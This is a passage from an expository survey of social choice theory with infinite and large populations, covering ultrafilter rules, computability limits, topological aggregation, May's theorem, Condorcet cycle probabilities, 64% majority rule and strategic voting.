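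Laguzzi (2020), in *The Non-Democratic Side of Regular Sets*, is more sympathetic to infinite populations and to limited uses of the axiom of choice. Laguzzi considers votes between two alternatives, where a rule amounts to a set of infinite sequences of votes. Set theorists call some of these sets regular, and in some models without the axiom of choice, every set is regular in Laguzzi's sense. For any regular rule, one can fix some people's votes so that the outcome is settled while infinitely many people have yet to vote. Laguzzi concludes that irregular rules, which need some form of choice, look "more democratic".

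This standard is too demanding. If a rule adopts any alternative whose supporters have a density above one half, then once 60% of the list have voted for an alternative, the other 40% make no difference, which is how majority rule is supposed to work.

### Limiting the coalitions

All these difficulties arise because the rule has to handle every possible coalition, including those that nobody could describe. In 1980 T. E. Armstrong generalised the problem by allowing only some coalitions to be observable. The observable coalitions must form a Boolean algebra, meaning that if two coalitions are observable, so are their union, their overlap and their complements. The rule only has to handle profiles in which, for any two alternatives, the people who prefer one to the other form an observable coalition. This limits how preferences can vary from person to person, but each person can still have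 any preferences. Armstrong showed that Arrow's conditions still lead to an ultrafilter, but it only has to classify the observable coalitions.

*Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators* (Mihara, 1999) uses this framework to construct an explicit non-dictatorial rule. A coalition is observable if an algorithm can decide, given a person's number, whether that person is a member. There are only countably many algorithms, so one can list these coalitions. Mihara goes through the list and keeps a coalition if infinitely many people belong both to it and to all the coalitions kept so far. Society prefers x to y exactly when the set of people who prefer x to y is one of the kept coalitions.

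Suppose the list begins with the even-numbered people, the first million people, the odd-numbered people and the multiples of three. Mihara's procedure keeps the even-numbered people. It rejects the first million because that group is finite, and the odd-numbered people because none of them are even-numbered. It keeps the multiples of three because infinitely many numbers are multiples of both two and three. The multiples of six are now decisive, although they make up only a sixth of the population. This construction does not need the axiom of choice, because each decision follows from the earlier ones.

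### Why no algorithm can apply the rule

Mihara's rule is completely defined, but applying it requires knowing whether certain groups are infinite, and no algorithm can determine this in every case. Every other non-dictatorial rule for these coalitions has a similar problem, for reasons Eastaugh explains.

For any computer program, let person v belong to coalition C if the program stops within v steps. We can check whether person v is a member by running the program for v steps. If the program stops after 1,000 steps, C contains everyone except the first 999 people, so C is decisive under any non-dictatorial rule. If the program never stops, C is empty. Suppose that the members of C prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Society then prefers x if the program eventually stops, and y if it does not. We could therefore use an algorithm for applying the rule to determine whether any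 program stops. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it.

Mihara (1997), in *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability*, had already proved that every computable rule satisfying weak Pareto and independence is dictatorial. For alternatives x and y, the algorithm receives three programs, which recognise the people who prefer x, those who prefer y and those who are indifferent. The result holds even though Mihara allows a different algorithm for each pair of alternatives. A rule that always copies one person's ordering is easy to compute, because the algorithm only has to check which group that person is in.

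Mihara measures how far his explicit rule is from being computable by giving an algorithm access to an oracle that determines whether a program that prints numbers will print only finitely many different ones. With this oracle, the algorithm can list the coalitions, decide which to keep and work out society's preference. The oracle is strictly more powerful than one that solves the halting problem, and Mihara left open whether a halting-problem oracle would be enough for some non-dictatorial rule. He warns that the result only compares the difficulty of two problems and does not show that anyone could solve either.

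Eastaugh reaches a similar conclusion through reverse mathematics, which studies which axioms a theorem needs by trying to derive them from the theorem. Working in a weak system that corresponds roughly to computable mathematics, Eastaugh proves that Fishburn's theorem for societies with countably many people, coalitions and profiles is equivalent to arithmetical comprehension. This axiom states that if one can define a property of whole numbers using arithmetic and phrases such as "for every number" and "there is a number", then the set of numbers with that property exists. For example, it guarantees that the code numbers of all programs that eventually stop form a set, although no algorithm can decide which numbers are in it.

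In this setting, Fishburn's theorem needs the same axiom as the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, the standard calculus result that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence. This axiom is much weaker than the assumption that every infinite set has a free ultrafilter, but because the theorem needs it, there is still no general method for producing computable rules.

Arrow's theorem itself can be proved from much weaker axioms. Eastaugh proves it in the weak starting system and shows that it also holds in primitive recursive arithmetic, a system for reasoning about whole numbers that does not mention infinite sets. For any fixed number of people and alternatives there are finitely many rules, so a computer could in principle check them all.

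| Coalitions the rule must handle | Can anyone specify a non-dictatorial rule? | Can an algorithm apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every subset of an endless list | Not with a proof in ZF that it works | No |
| Those whose membership an algorithm can decide | Yes, Mihara did | No, unless it has an oracle |
| Finite groups and groups missing only finitely many people | Yes: follow the infinite side | Yes, if each coalition comes with a list of its members or of those missing |

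The last case achieves computability only under the restriction, mentioned earlier, that Mihara considers trivial.

### Is a rule that nobody can specify a solution?

Critics of Fishburn's escape from Arrow's theorem can argue as follows:

1. A solution for a real society must be a procedure that people can carry out.
2. People can carry out a procedure only if someone can specify it.
3. With infinitely many voters, specifying a non-dictatorial rule that meets Arrow's other conditions also specifies a free ultrafilter.
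4. Nobody can specify a free ultrafilter.
5. Therefore, Fishburn's rules are not a solution for a real society.

Arrow described his rules as procedures. Mihara adds that an algorithm gives the same result whoever carries it out, so it leaves officials no room for personal judgement. One could reply that an existence theorem does not need to provide a constitution. Fishburn said he was interested in the mathematics rather than its interpretation, and he showed that Arrow's theorem depends on a finite electorate. But anyone who gives this reply can no longer claim that Fishburn's rules help a real society.

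The link between rules and ultrafilters is a theorem, so the easiest claim to challenge is that nobody can specify a free ultrafilter. In Armstrong's framework, that claim is false when the observable coalitions are those that an algorithm can recognise, because Mihara specified such an ultrafilter. The critic can respond that carrying out a procedure requires an algorithm as well as a definition. The conclusion then follows from the halting problem, except when the observable coalitions are so limited that the problem becomes trivial.

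Mihara also defends his rule by interpreting the infinite population differently. Five experts, for example, might be choosing a policy for a new medicine without knowing which of infinitely many possible states of the world is true. We can treat each expert in each state as a separate "individual". A rule that follows a small coalition may then just be ignoring unlikely states. However, this interpretation brings back an ordinary dictator. The individuals fall into five groups, one for each expert, and exactly one group is decisive. Whenever that group's expert prefers x to y in every state, so does society, even if the other four experts always disagree.

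Luc Lauwers and Luc Van Liedekerke raised a different objection in 1995, which Litak quotes. They argued that aggregation should pick out what holds for "almost all" individuals, whereas an ultrafilter can pick out what holds for only a fraction of them. They also argued that the construction has "an insuperable arbitrariness". Mihara agrees that ultrafilters model "almost all" poorly, but doubts that a good social choice must always reflect the preferences of almost all individuals, particularly when the individuals are not ordinary people.

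The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer, and it also applies to Mihara's explicit rule. In the example above, the even-numbered people became decisive only because they came before the odd-numbered people in the list of coalitions; the reverse order would have made the odd-numbered people decisive. That order depends on how someone chose to number computer programs, which is no reason to give one half of the population power over the other.

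## Requiring that small changes in preferences have small effects

The arguments that lead to decisive coalitions and ultrafilters rely heavily on independence, because it links the social preference in one profile to that in another. In 1980 Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a different link, continuity, which requires that if two profiles are close, their social preferences are close too.

This requirement, called continuity, suits choices that vary by degrees, such as how to divide a budget, where two preferences can differ by too little for anyone to notice. *Topological social choice* (Lauwers, 1999) gives the rationale that small errors in reporting or observing preferences should not have large effects on the collective decision. The requirement means little without a definition of which preferences are close, since every rule is continuous if only identical preferences count as close.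 *Topological theories of social choice* (Baigent, 2010) critically examines the case for continuity because all the main results in this field depend on it.

Chichilnisky combined continuity with anonymity and unanimity, which requires that if everyone has the same preference, society has it too.

### Averaging directions

Suppose a town can change its spending on parks and libraries. On a map of possible budgets, north means more for parks and east means more for libraries, while south and west mean cuts. Each person wants to move the budget in some direction. If we ignore how strongly people feel, each preference is only a direction, which we can represent as a point on a circle.

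If Ann wants to go north and Ben east, north-east is a natural compromise. If Ben wants to go south, there is no natural compromise, since east and west are equally good. If Ben's direction is 179 degrees clockwise from north, the halfway direction is 89.5 degrees, almost due east. If it is 181 degrees, the halfway direction is almost due west, so a two-degree change in Ben's preference nearly reverses the compromise.

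Other formulas fail in other cases. If two people want to go almost due north, at bearings of 1 and 359 degrees, averaging the numbers gives 180 degrees, which is due south. Lauwers describes a rule for two people that is continuous and unanimous but not anonymous. It follows the first person when the two are exactly opposed and leans towards the second when they nearly agree.

No rule has all three properties, and we can prove this by counting turns. Suppose Ann's direction stays fixed while Ben's turns once around the compass. Society's direction ends where it began, so it has made a whole number of turns, d. This number is the same for every direction Ann could have, because changing her direction gradually could only change d gradually, and a whole number can't change gradually. By anonymity, society also makes d turns if Ann's direction turns once while Ben's stays fixed.

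If Ann and Ben turn once together, always in agreement, then by unanimity society also turns exactly once. But this joint turn can be gradually changed into one where Ann turns first and Ben follows, without changing the number of times society turns. Society then turns d times for each of them, so 2d = 1, which is impossible because d is a whole number. For n people the equation is nd = 1, so the same problem arises with a million people as with two. The theorem also holds for spheres of higher dimension, which represent directions of change in a budget with more items.

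Giving up anonymity is of limited help. Lauwers shows that if a continuous rule on a sphere satisfies the Pareto condition, each person's number of turns is 0 or 1, and the numbers still add up to 1. Exactly one person therefore has a 1, and that person can bring about any social direction, whatever the others want, by reporting a suitable preference. *Topological aggregation, the twin paradox and the no show paradox* (2016) adds that every continuous rule on a sphere sometimes penalises people for taking part, or for being joined by somebody who agrees with them.

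### Preferences that can shrink to a point

A space is contractible if one can shrink it continuously to a single point without leaving it. A disc and an arc are contractible, but a full circle is not. Chichilnisky and Heal (1983), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox*, proved that for a broad class of preference spaces, a continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule exists for every finite number of people if and only if the space is contractible. Weinberger (2002), in *On the Topological Social Choice Problem*, strengthened one half of this result by showing that if a connected space built from finitely many simple pieces has such a rule for even one group size above one, the space must be contractible.

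If nobody in the town wants to cut either budget, all the preferred directions lie on the quarter circle from north to east. We can draw each as an arrow of length 1, average the arrows, and stretch the result until it reaches the arc. This works because arrows within 90 degrees of one another never cancel out. There are many other ways to move the average to the arc, each giving a different rule, and some of these rules favour certain preferences over others.

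Chichilnisky and Heal present contractibility as a generalisation of earlier conditions such as limited agreement and single-peakedness, where each person has a favourite point on a line and likes options less the further they are from it. In the town, the limited agreement is that nobody wants cuts. Lauwers finds it hard to interpret every contractible space this way. The agreement can also be very slight, and although contractibility guarantees that some rule satisfies the three conditions, it does not guarantee that the rule is sensible. If people agree only that nobody wants to go exactly due north, the rest of the circle is contractible, and averaging the bearings is a continuous rule on it. But this is the same rule that sends people due south when they want to go at 1 and 359 degrees.

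Yuliy Baryshnikov showed in 1993 that Arrow's theorem has a similar geometry. The six strict rankings of x, y and z form a ring in which neighbours differ by one swap: xyz, yxz, yzx, zyx, zxy, xzy and back to xyz. Removing the two rankings that put y last leaves an arc of four, which are the single-peaked rankings for alternatives arranged in the order x, y, z. With only these four, a rule can satisfy Arrow's other conditions without being a dictatorship.

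### The same condition for a continuum

In *Topological aggregation of preferences*, Candeal, Chichilnisky and Induráin extend the theory to a continuum population. Two profiles are close if almost everyone's preference in one is close to their preference in the other. Anonymity requires that if the population is divided into groups of equal weight whose members all agree, the outcome stays the same when these groups exchange preferences. They prove that a continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule exists if and only if the space of preferences is contractible.

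One direction of the proof reduces the continuum to the finite case. If there were a suitable rule for the full circle, Ann and Ben could use it by assigning Ann's preference to half of the interval and Ben's to the other half. This would give them a suitable two-person rule, which is impossible.

The other direction constructs a rule by integration. If 60% of the town want to go north and 40% east, the average arrow is 0.6 north and 0.4 east. Stretching it to the arc gives a direction about 34 degrees east of north. For other contractible spaces, Candeal and colleagues place the space inside a larger convex one, where averages always exist. They integrate people's preferences there and map the result continuously back to the original space.

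They also prove that one can continuously deform every suitable rule into an average of this kind. This is less informative than it sounds, because in a contractible space one can deform any continuous rule into any other, including one that always returns the same preference.

An infinite population therefore does not avoid the impossibility here, although it did under Arrow's conditions. The results differ because anonymity is a much stronger requirement than a ban on dictators.

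For an infinite list of people, whether a suitable rule exists depends on which profiles count as close. Suppose two profiles are close when they match on a long enough initial stretch of the list. If the first million people want to go north and everyone else wants to go east, the profile is close to unanimity for north. Swapping the first million with the second million makes it close to unanimity for east, but finite anonymity requires the same outcome for both profiles. As we replace a million with larger and larger numbers, continuity and unanimity require that shared outcome to approach both north and east, so no rule can satisfy all the conditions. This problem disappears if "close" instead means that each person's preference is nearly the same in both profiles. Lauwers reports that, under this definition, a continuous and unanimous rule with bounded anonymity exists for compact spaces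 of the usual kind exactly when the space is contractible.

### Taking the limit of an endless list

In *Social Choice with Infinite Populations*, written in 1979, Chichilnisky and Heal gave up anonymity instead. If people's preferences approach a limit further down the list, society adopts that limit. For example, suppose person n wants to go 90/n degrees east of north, so the directions are 90, 45, 30 degrees and so on. Society then goes due north, although no individual wants exactly that.

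If the preferences do not settle, a free ultrafilter selects one of the preferences around which infinitely many people cluster. When odd-numbered people want to go north and even-numbered people want to go east, society goes north or east, not north-east. The rule has no dictator, because changing one person's preference doesn't affect the limit. It is also continuous. If nobody's direction turns by more than one degree, society's direction doesn't either. The rule works even on the full circle because it is not anonymous.

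Chichilnisky and Heal identified the drawbacks of their own rule. Like Fishburn's rules, it is a limit of dictatorial rules, and the ultrafilter acts as an "asymptotic dictator". In their terms, a group controls the rule if changing other people's preferences never affects the outcome. For any T, the people after the first T form such a group. If people's weights have a finite total, this group's weight shrinks towards zero as T grows. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the people after the twentieth determine the outcome, although together they have less than one millionth of the total weight.

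The controlling group in this example, everyone after the twentieth person, looks small because later people are given less weight. Measured by density, it counts as the whole population. The finding still holds under density, because a free ultrafilter also contains groups with a density of one thousandth or less, and each of them controls the rule. The same vanishing groups are decisive under Fishburn's rules, and replacing independence with continuity has not removed them. Lauwers reports more generally that, under the stricter notion of closeness, the coalitions that can manipulate a continuous Pareto rule on a sphere form an ultrafilter.

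The two kinds of rule do differ when preferences become ever weaker along the list. In the example with 90/n degrees, everyone strictly prefers a step due east to staying put, but society's preferred direction is due north, so society is indifferent between the two. The limit rule therefore violates the weak Pareto condition as Arrow stated it, and satisfies only the weaker requirement that society never opposes a unanimous preference. A rule like Fishburn's would rank the step east above staying put, as everyone does. But if the step turned even slightly to the south, all but finitely many people would prefer staying put, and the rule would then rank staying put higher. Chichilnisky and Heal use such a case to show that these rules can produce a discontinuous social preference even when every individual's preference is continuous.

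### Is the circle to blame?

The circle has no point for indifference, which is the obvious social preference when Ann wants to go north and Ben wants to go south. Adding a separate point for it doesn't help, because the social preference would have to jump to that point.

*Null preference and the resolution of the topological social choice paradox* (Greenfield and Zhang, 2018) adds indifference as a possible social preference and uses a notion of closeness that makes the enlarged space contractible, which removes the impossibility. Society is indifferent exactly when there is a tie, and for spheres of any dimension the tied profiles have measure zero.

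Huang (2009), in *Is a continuous rational social aggregation impossible on continuum spaces?*, argues that the discontinuity does not come from aggregation. He divides the process into two steps: combining the individual preferences into a social utility function, and reducing that function to a ranking. He constructs rules for which the first step is continuous and anonymous and satisfies even the strong Pareto condition. The discontinuity arises in the second step, and would do so even with a single person. The utility functions x, x/2, x/3, ... approach zero, which represents complete indifference, but each of them represents the same ranking, in which more is better.

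The first step has its own drawbacks. Huang scores an alternative for each person roughly by the size of the set of alternatives that the person ranks below it, then averages the scores. This resembles the Borda count, and the result depends on how one measures the set of alternatives. In *Existence Theorems of Continuous Social Aggregation for Infinite Discrete Alternatives*, Chen and Huang (2017) do the same for an infinite list of alternatives, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They note that other weights can produce different social utilities from the same preferences.

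Recent work on finitely many alternatives confirms that the existence of a suitable rule can depend on whether people may be indifferent between all the alternatives. Fang (2026), in *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains*, replaces continuity with the condition that if people only turn strict preferences into ties, society's ranking may change only in the same way. For three alternatives, 12 of the 13 possible orderings form a circle, and no rule on them that meets this condition is both anonymous and unanimous. Fang leaves out the thirteenth, total indifference, because including it would make every set of preferences contractible. With it included, a simple rule meets all the conditions by ranking one set of alternatives above the rest only if everybody does. But under this rule, one person whose ranking is the opposite of everyone else's would make a society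 of 8 billion indifferent between all the alternatives.

The objection shows that preferences can be aggregated even when they are opposed, but it does less to answer the practical worry behind continuity. With indifference added, Ben's two-degree turn still swings society's preference from almost due east to almost due west. The rule counts as continuous only because it passes through indifference, which the new definition places close to every direction. Huang concedes that his version of this repair allows a single sequence of preferences to have several limits, and so might not be a good model.

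A better defence is that the swing hardly matters. Just before and just after the tie, Ann's and Ben's arrows almost cancel, and their average is less than 1% as long as either. If length measures how much is at stake, the town loses very little by going the wrong way. However, this defence requires comparing the strengths of Ann's and Ben's preferences, and Chichilnisky gave every arrow the same length so that her framework would use only ordinal information.

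## Majority rule with very many voters

Majority rule selects the option with more supporters, regardless of how strongly people feel. Telling which side is larger is easy in a committee but surprisingly hard in an infinite list of people.

If odd-numbered people prefer a and even-numbered people prefer b, rearranging the list can turn this even split into a three-to-one majority, as it turned 60% support into 10% earlier. A rule with full anonymity must therefore give the same result for both the even split and the majority.

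### May's theorem on an endless list

In 1952 Kenneth May proved that when a finite group chooses between two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies these conditions:

- Anonymity: the result stays the same when people swap preferences.
- Neutrality: if everyone reverses their preference, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an alternative is tied or winning and someone switches to it, it wins.

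If a hundred voters split 50–50 and then all reverse their preferences, neutrality requires the result to reverse. But the split is still 50–50, so anonymity requires the result to stay the same. Only a tie satisfies both. By positive responsiveness, one voter switching sides breaks the tie in favor of the larger side, and further switches in the same direction keep that side winning. If we require only monotonicity, meaning that extra support never hurts an alternative, we also admit quota rules, such as one that requires two thirds for a win and declares a tie otherwise.

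Fey examines how much of this result holds with infinitely many voters. Very little does under full anonymity, neutrality and monotonicity. A surviving rule fixes a number, say ten, and lets an alternative win only if fewer than ten people oppose it, so two infinite sides always tie. No rule also satisfies positive responsiveness. If the voters are numbered, an alternative must tie when only the voters at multiples of four support it and everyone else opposes it, and it must still tie when all the even-numbered voters support it. Positive responsiveness requires the added support to break the tie. Requiring only finite anonymity allows too many rules, including the ultrafilter rules described earlier.

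Bounded anonymity, the intermediate condition described earlier, works better because it requires a rule to treat two groups alike if they have the same density and both they and their complements are infinite. Some bounded rearrangement turns one such group into the other. By May's argument, a group with density one half must therefore tie. Fey proves that with neutrality and monotonicity, the main rules left are density q-rules, where an alternative wins if the density of its supporters is above a threshold q of at least one half. The only others are the rules with a fixed number of opponents. To single out majority rule, Fey also requires a tie to break whenever a group of positive density switches sides. May's own condition, where a single switch is enough, does not work here because one person does not change any density.

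These results cover only groups that have a density. Fey's defence is that almost all groups do, because if we toss a fair coin for each person to decide who is in the group, the share of heads converges with probability one. But it converges to one half, so by this standard almost all electorates are exactly tied. A biased coin gives a better defence, since if each person independently prefers a with probability 0.6, the supporters of a have density 0.6 with probability one. A group lacks a density only if opinion swings back and forth along the list in ever longer runs, which is easier to imagine for generations than for voters.

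Fey's conditions allow some odd results for such lists. Fey constructs a rule under which an alternative wins only if its supporters have a density above two thirds or, when they have no density, include a subgroup whose density is above two thirds. Some groups have a share that fluctuates forever and eventually stays above two thirds, but contain no subgroup of positive density. When such a group supports an alternative, the rule produces a tie, even though it satisfies neutrality, monotonicity and bounded anonymity.

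None of this is needed with a continuum of voters. Every permitted group then has a weight, and if the result depends only on weights, May's proof takes two lines. By neutrality, an even split is a tie. If a group of positive weight that switches sides always breaks a tie in favor of the side it joins, then the side with more weight wins.

### Does a large electorate get rid of cycles?

A large population does not prevent Condorcet cycles. The earlier example, in which three equal groups rank the alternatives abc, bca and cab, gives the same two-thirds majorities for three people, 8 billion or a continuum. With more alternatives, the majorities in a cycle can be larger. For example, if a hundred equal groups rank a hundred alternatives in the same circular order, but each group starts at a different alternative, then 99% of people prefer each alternative to the next one around the circle.

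How often cycles occur depends on how the rankings are generated. The traditional assumption, impartial culture, is that each voter independently picks one of the possible rankings, all equally likely. With three voters and three alternatives, there are 6³ = 216 possible profiles. A cycle occurs only if the three voters hold the rankings abc, bca and cab, one each, or the three reverse rankings. Each set can be assigned to the voters in six ways, so the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or 5.6%.

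For a large electorate we can use a normal approximation. Give each voter a score of +1 if they rank a above b and −1 otherwise, and do the same for a against c. The two scores agree when a voter ranks a first or last, which happens two thirds of the time, and disagree when a is in the middle, so their correlation is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The central limit theorem then implies that a beats both rivals with probability

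1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π ≈ 0.304.

An alternative that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote is a Condorcet winner. With three alternatives, each is equally likely to be the Condorcet winner, and the chance that there is one approaches about 91.2% as the number of voters grows. The remaining 8.8% is the chance of a cycle. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) derives the corresponding limit for any number of alternatives. The limit is very accurate even for small odd numbers of voters. For even numbers, ties make the chance of a Condorcet winner start well below the limit, and it gradually rises toward it.

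It would be a mistake to conclude that large electorates have cycles 8.8% of the time. Under impartial culture every pair of alternatives is expected to split 50–50. With a million voters, the share that prefers a to b typically differs from one half by about 0.05 percentage points, so the 8.8% describes what happens among near-ties. A tiny change in the probabilities makes this plain:

| Probabilities of the six rankings | Chance of a cycle, 3 voters | Chance of a cycle, 1 million voters |
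|---|---|---|
| All equal | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| abc one percentage point higher, cba one lower | 5.6% | Practically zero |
| abc, bca and cab each one point higher, the others one lower | 5.6% | Practically 100% |

In both the second and third rows, the expected majorities are 51% for a over b and 51% for b over c. The second row also has an expected 51% for a over c, while the third has 51% for c over a, which makes a cycle. Three voters are too few to show the difference. With a million voters, one percentage point is twenty standard deviations, so the actual majorities almost certainly match the expected ones. Whether a large electorate has a cycle therefore depends on whether the distribution of preferences already has one. *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* gives the limits for arbitrary distributions of rankings, including every case with three alternatives.

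Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, instead chose the shares of the six rankings at random, with all combinations equally likely, and about 6% of the combinations produced a cycle. This figure is more informative about large populations than the 8.8%, because it does not depend on near-ties. But real opinions are not random in this way either.

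### Many alternatives

Liu and colleagues focus mainly on long lists of alternatives. They consider people who rank a language model's possible responses, and ask whether one can score the responses so that the majority always prefers the response with the higher score. If there are no ties, such scores exist exactly when the majority's preferences contain no cycle.

They prove that under impartial culture, with at least three people and n responses, the chance of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. When the number of people is odd, this follows from dividing the responses into separate sets of three. For example, 300 responses make 100 sets. Each set has at least a 5.6% chance of containing a cycle, independently of the others, so the chance that none does is at most 0.944¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.

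Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, in which responses have different weights. A person picks their favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the second-best from the rest in the same way, and so on. If the weights all lie between two positive bounds, the chance of a cycle again approaches one as the number of responses grows. They conclude that no scoring of the responses can fully capture human preferences.

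This conclusion holds for majorities within a fixed panel, but not for the population the panel comes from. In the Luce model, someone prefers a response of weight 2 to one of weight 1 with probability 2/3, and in general more people prefer the heavier response. As the panel grows and the list of responses stays the same, the majority comes to favor the heavier response in every pair and cycles disappear, unless some weights are equal. This is consistent with the theorem, whose constants can depend on the size of the panel. Cycles appear because a long list contains many responses with nearly equal weights, and a small panel's majorities can easily form a cycle among them.

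A cycle among some alternatives need not affect which one comes first. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which three form a cycle, but the fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote and is therefore the Condorcet winner. But a long list also makes a Condorcet winner unlikely. In *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022), Lisa Sauermann proved that with 2k − 1 voters, n alternatives and impartial culture, the chance of a winner shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/k). With three voters this is n^(−1/2), so a hundred times as many alternatives make a winner a tenth as likely. With five voters the exponent is −2/3, and it approaches −1 as the electorate grows, so more voters make the problem worse under impartial culture. Where there is no winner, some theorists let society choose by a lottery with calculated odds, a method known as maximal lotteries.

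### A 64% majority

Under impartial culture, a person's view of one alternative reveals almost nothing about their view of similar ones. The spatial model of politics instead represents each alternative as a point whose coordinates might be the tax rate and school spending. Each person has an ideal point and prefers alternatives closer to it.

With one dimension, the median voter's ideal point beats every other alternative. With more dimensions, a point can be undefeated only if exactly as many voters want to move from it in any given range of directions as in the opposite range. The slightest asymmetry violates this condition. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980) extended the condition to a continuum of voters in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*. Banks, Duggan and Le Breton (2003) prove in *Social Choice and Electoral Competition in the General Spatial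 Model* that even with a continuum of voters, almost every assignment of preferences leaves no undefeated alternative.

Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, asked how large a majority a society must require to prevent cycles. If preferences are unrestricted, only unanimity is enough, as the circle of a hundred alternatives illustrates. Their answer of 64% requires a degree of consensus. Voters must have spatial preferences, and the density of their ideal points must be log-concave, as Banks and colleagues state the condition, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. A bell curve meets this condition, as does an even spread over a region without dents or holes, but two distant camps with an empty middle do not.

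The proof uses the mean voter, whose ideal point is the average of everyone's. People who prefer x to y have ideal points on x's side of the line halfway between the two alternatives (a plane or its equivalent in higher dimensions). By a geometric theorem, if the density of ideal points is log-concave, any side with more than 1 − 1/e of the population, about 63.2%, contains the mean. So if 64% prefer x to y, the mean voter does too. No alternative can therefore win 64% of the vote against the mean voter's favourite. Cycles of 64% majorities are also impossible, since the mean voter's preferences would have to be cyclic.

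When voters are spread evenly over a triangle, for example, a 50% threshold is not enough. A line through the mean, parallel to one side, leaves 5/9 of the area next to that side, so an alternative slightly closer to that side than the mean wins almost 56% of the vote. If voters instead form three compact camps at the corners of a triangle, the assumption about the density fails. The 64% rule then fails too, because for any position there is another that is closer to two of the three camps.

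The rule's drawback is that it leaves many questions undecided. If 60% of voters want to leave a bad status quo, a 64% rule keeps it in place. The theorem guarantees that an undefeated alternative exists, but not that society will reach it.

Large electorates also help by making the alternatives in serious contention almost the same, even though majority rule remains unstable in the strict sense. Suppose voters' ideal points are drawn at random from a symmetric density in several dimensions. Banks and colleagues point out that for any finite number of voters, there is almost surely no undefeated alternative. But the uncovered set shrinks towards the centre as the electorate grows. When there are no ties, this set consists of the alternatives that beat every other alternative either directly or by beating something that beats it.

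### When the majority's choice is best for welfare

A Condorcet winner can be bad for overall welfare. If a proposal gives one unit of utility to each of 60% of voters and takes three units from each of the other 40%, it wins the vote and lowers average utility by 0.6. Pivato (2014), in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, asks when this doesn't happen.

For any two alternatives a and b, each person gains or loses some utility if society chooses a instead of b. A majority prefers a if the median gain is positive. Utilitarian welfare, here the average of people's utilities, is higher under a if the mean gain is positive. Pivato calls a profile "reasonable" if the median and mean gains have the same sign for every pair of alternatives. In a reasonable profile, majorities rank the alternatives in order of average utility, so the alternative with the highest average is the Condorcet winner. In the 60–40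 example, the median gain is 1 and the mean is −0.6, so that profile is not reasonable.

The median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean, so majority rule can pick the wrong side only when the average gain is small compared with how much people's gains vary.

Pivato proves that if people's utility functions are drawn independently from one reasonable distribution with finite variance, the probability of a reasonable profile approaches one as the population grows. For one set of constants, with seven alternatives and ten thousand voters, the probability is at least 97.5%. Normal distributions are reasonable as long as no two alternatives have the same mean utility. If two alternatives tie for the highest mean, the Condorcet winner still comes close to maximising welfare. Similar results hold in the spatial model when voters' ideal points are normally distributed or suitably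 symmetric around a centre. The alternative nearest the centre then wins.

A large population guarantees only that the profile resembles the distribution it is drawn from. If each person independently has a 60% chance of gaining one unit and a 40% chance of losing three, a bigger electorate makes it more certain that the majority will approve a proposal whose total losses outweigh its gains. Pivato's theorem is therefore most convincing where gains and losses are spread fairly evenly around the average, and least convincing for proposals that slightly benefit most people and badly hurt a minority. Independence is also a strong assumption, since people influence one another and belong to groups with shared interests.

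### One strategic vote, and a million

All this assumes that people vote according to their real preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, shows that they sometimes have reason not to. If a finite group uses a voting rule that has no dictator and can select any of three or more alternatives, then for some combination of preferences, someone gets a better result by misreporting theirs.

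In a large electorate, one misreported vote is unlikely to change the outcome. In *Social Choice in Large Populations with Single-Peaked Preferences*, Hellwig (2021) puts a voter's chance of being decisive on the order of 1/√n for n voters, or about one in a thousand for a million voters. With a continuum of voters, the chance is exactly zero, so every anonymous rule is trivially immune to individual manipulation.

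Groups of voters can change the result of a large election by voting strategically. Suppose 40% of voters rank the candidates abc, 35% bca and 25% cba, and the candidate with the most first places wins. Candidate a wins with 40%. If the supporters of c vote for b instead, b wins with 60%, which they prefer to a winning. No single voter could change this result, but millions of people who read the same polls can do so without meeting.

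Peleg and Peters prove a Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for a continuum of voters in which groups of positive weight may misreport together. The rule must ignore null sets and be able to select any of at least three alternatives. They divide the population into finitely many groups and treat each as a single voter. By the original theorem, one group must be a dictator. When the groups are divided further, the new dictator lies inside the old one, and the result is again an ultrafilter with an invisible dictator. They add that nobody can construct such a rule, so for practical purposes this is an impossibility theorem.

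The theorem still holds under the seemingly fairer demand that the rule withstand only conspiracies below some fixed size, say one millionth of the population. The proof then starts by dividing the population into groups smaller than that.

Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish take a more lenient approach in *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (2019). They assume that each person treats other people's reports as independent random draws in which every possible report has some chance of occurring. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if the most that anyone can expect to gain by misreporting shrinks to zero as the population grows. Their main applications are markets. An auction where all winners pay the same market-clearing price meets this standard, because one bidder among thousands barely affects the price. An auction where winners pay their own bids does not, because bidding less saves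 money however many rivals there are.

The two results are consistent because they concern different people with different information. Peleg and Peters require that no group can gain in any profile, including those where the vote is nearly tied. Azevedo and Budish consider one person who can't tell whether the vote is nearly tied. In an evenly divided electorate of a million, the winning margin has a standard deviation of about 1,000 votes. One person who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, while a thousand people who switch together, only 0.1% of the electorate, change it by 2,000.

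Azevedo and Budish's standard is too easy to meet in voting. Other people's random votes vary so much in total that one more vote for either side hardly changes the probability of any result, so every anonymous rule that makes one choice for everybody meets it. Hellwig describes a rule that provides less of a public good, such as parks, when people want more of it. In a continuum, no single person can gain by lying about their preferences under this rule, although the public as a whole could. Hellwig therefore argues that strategy-proofness for groups is the right requirement in a continuum, since only this version carries over to and from large finite populations.

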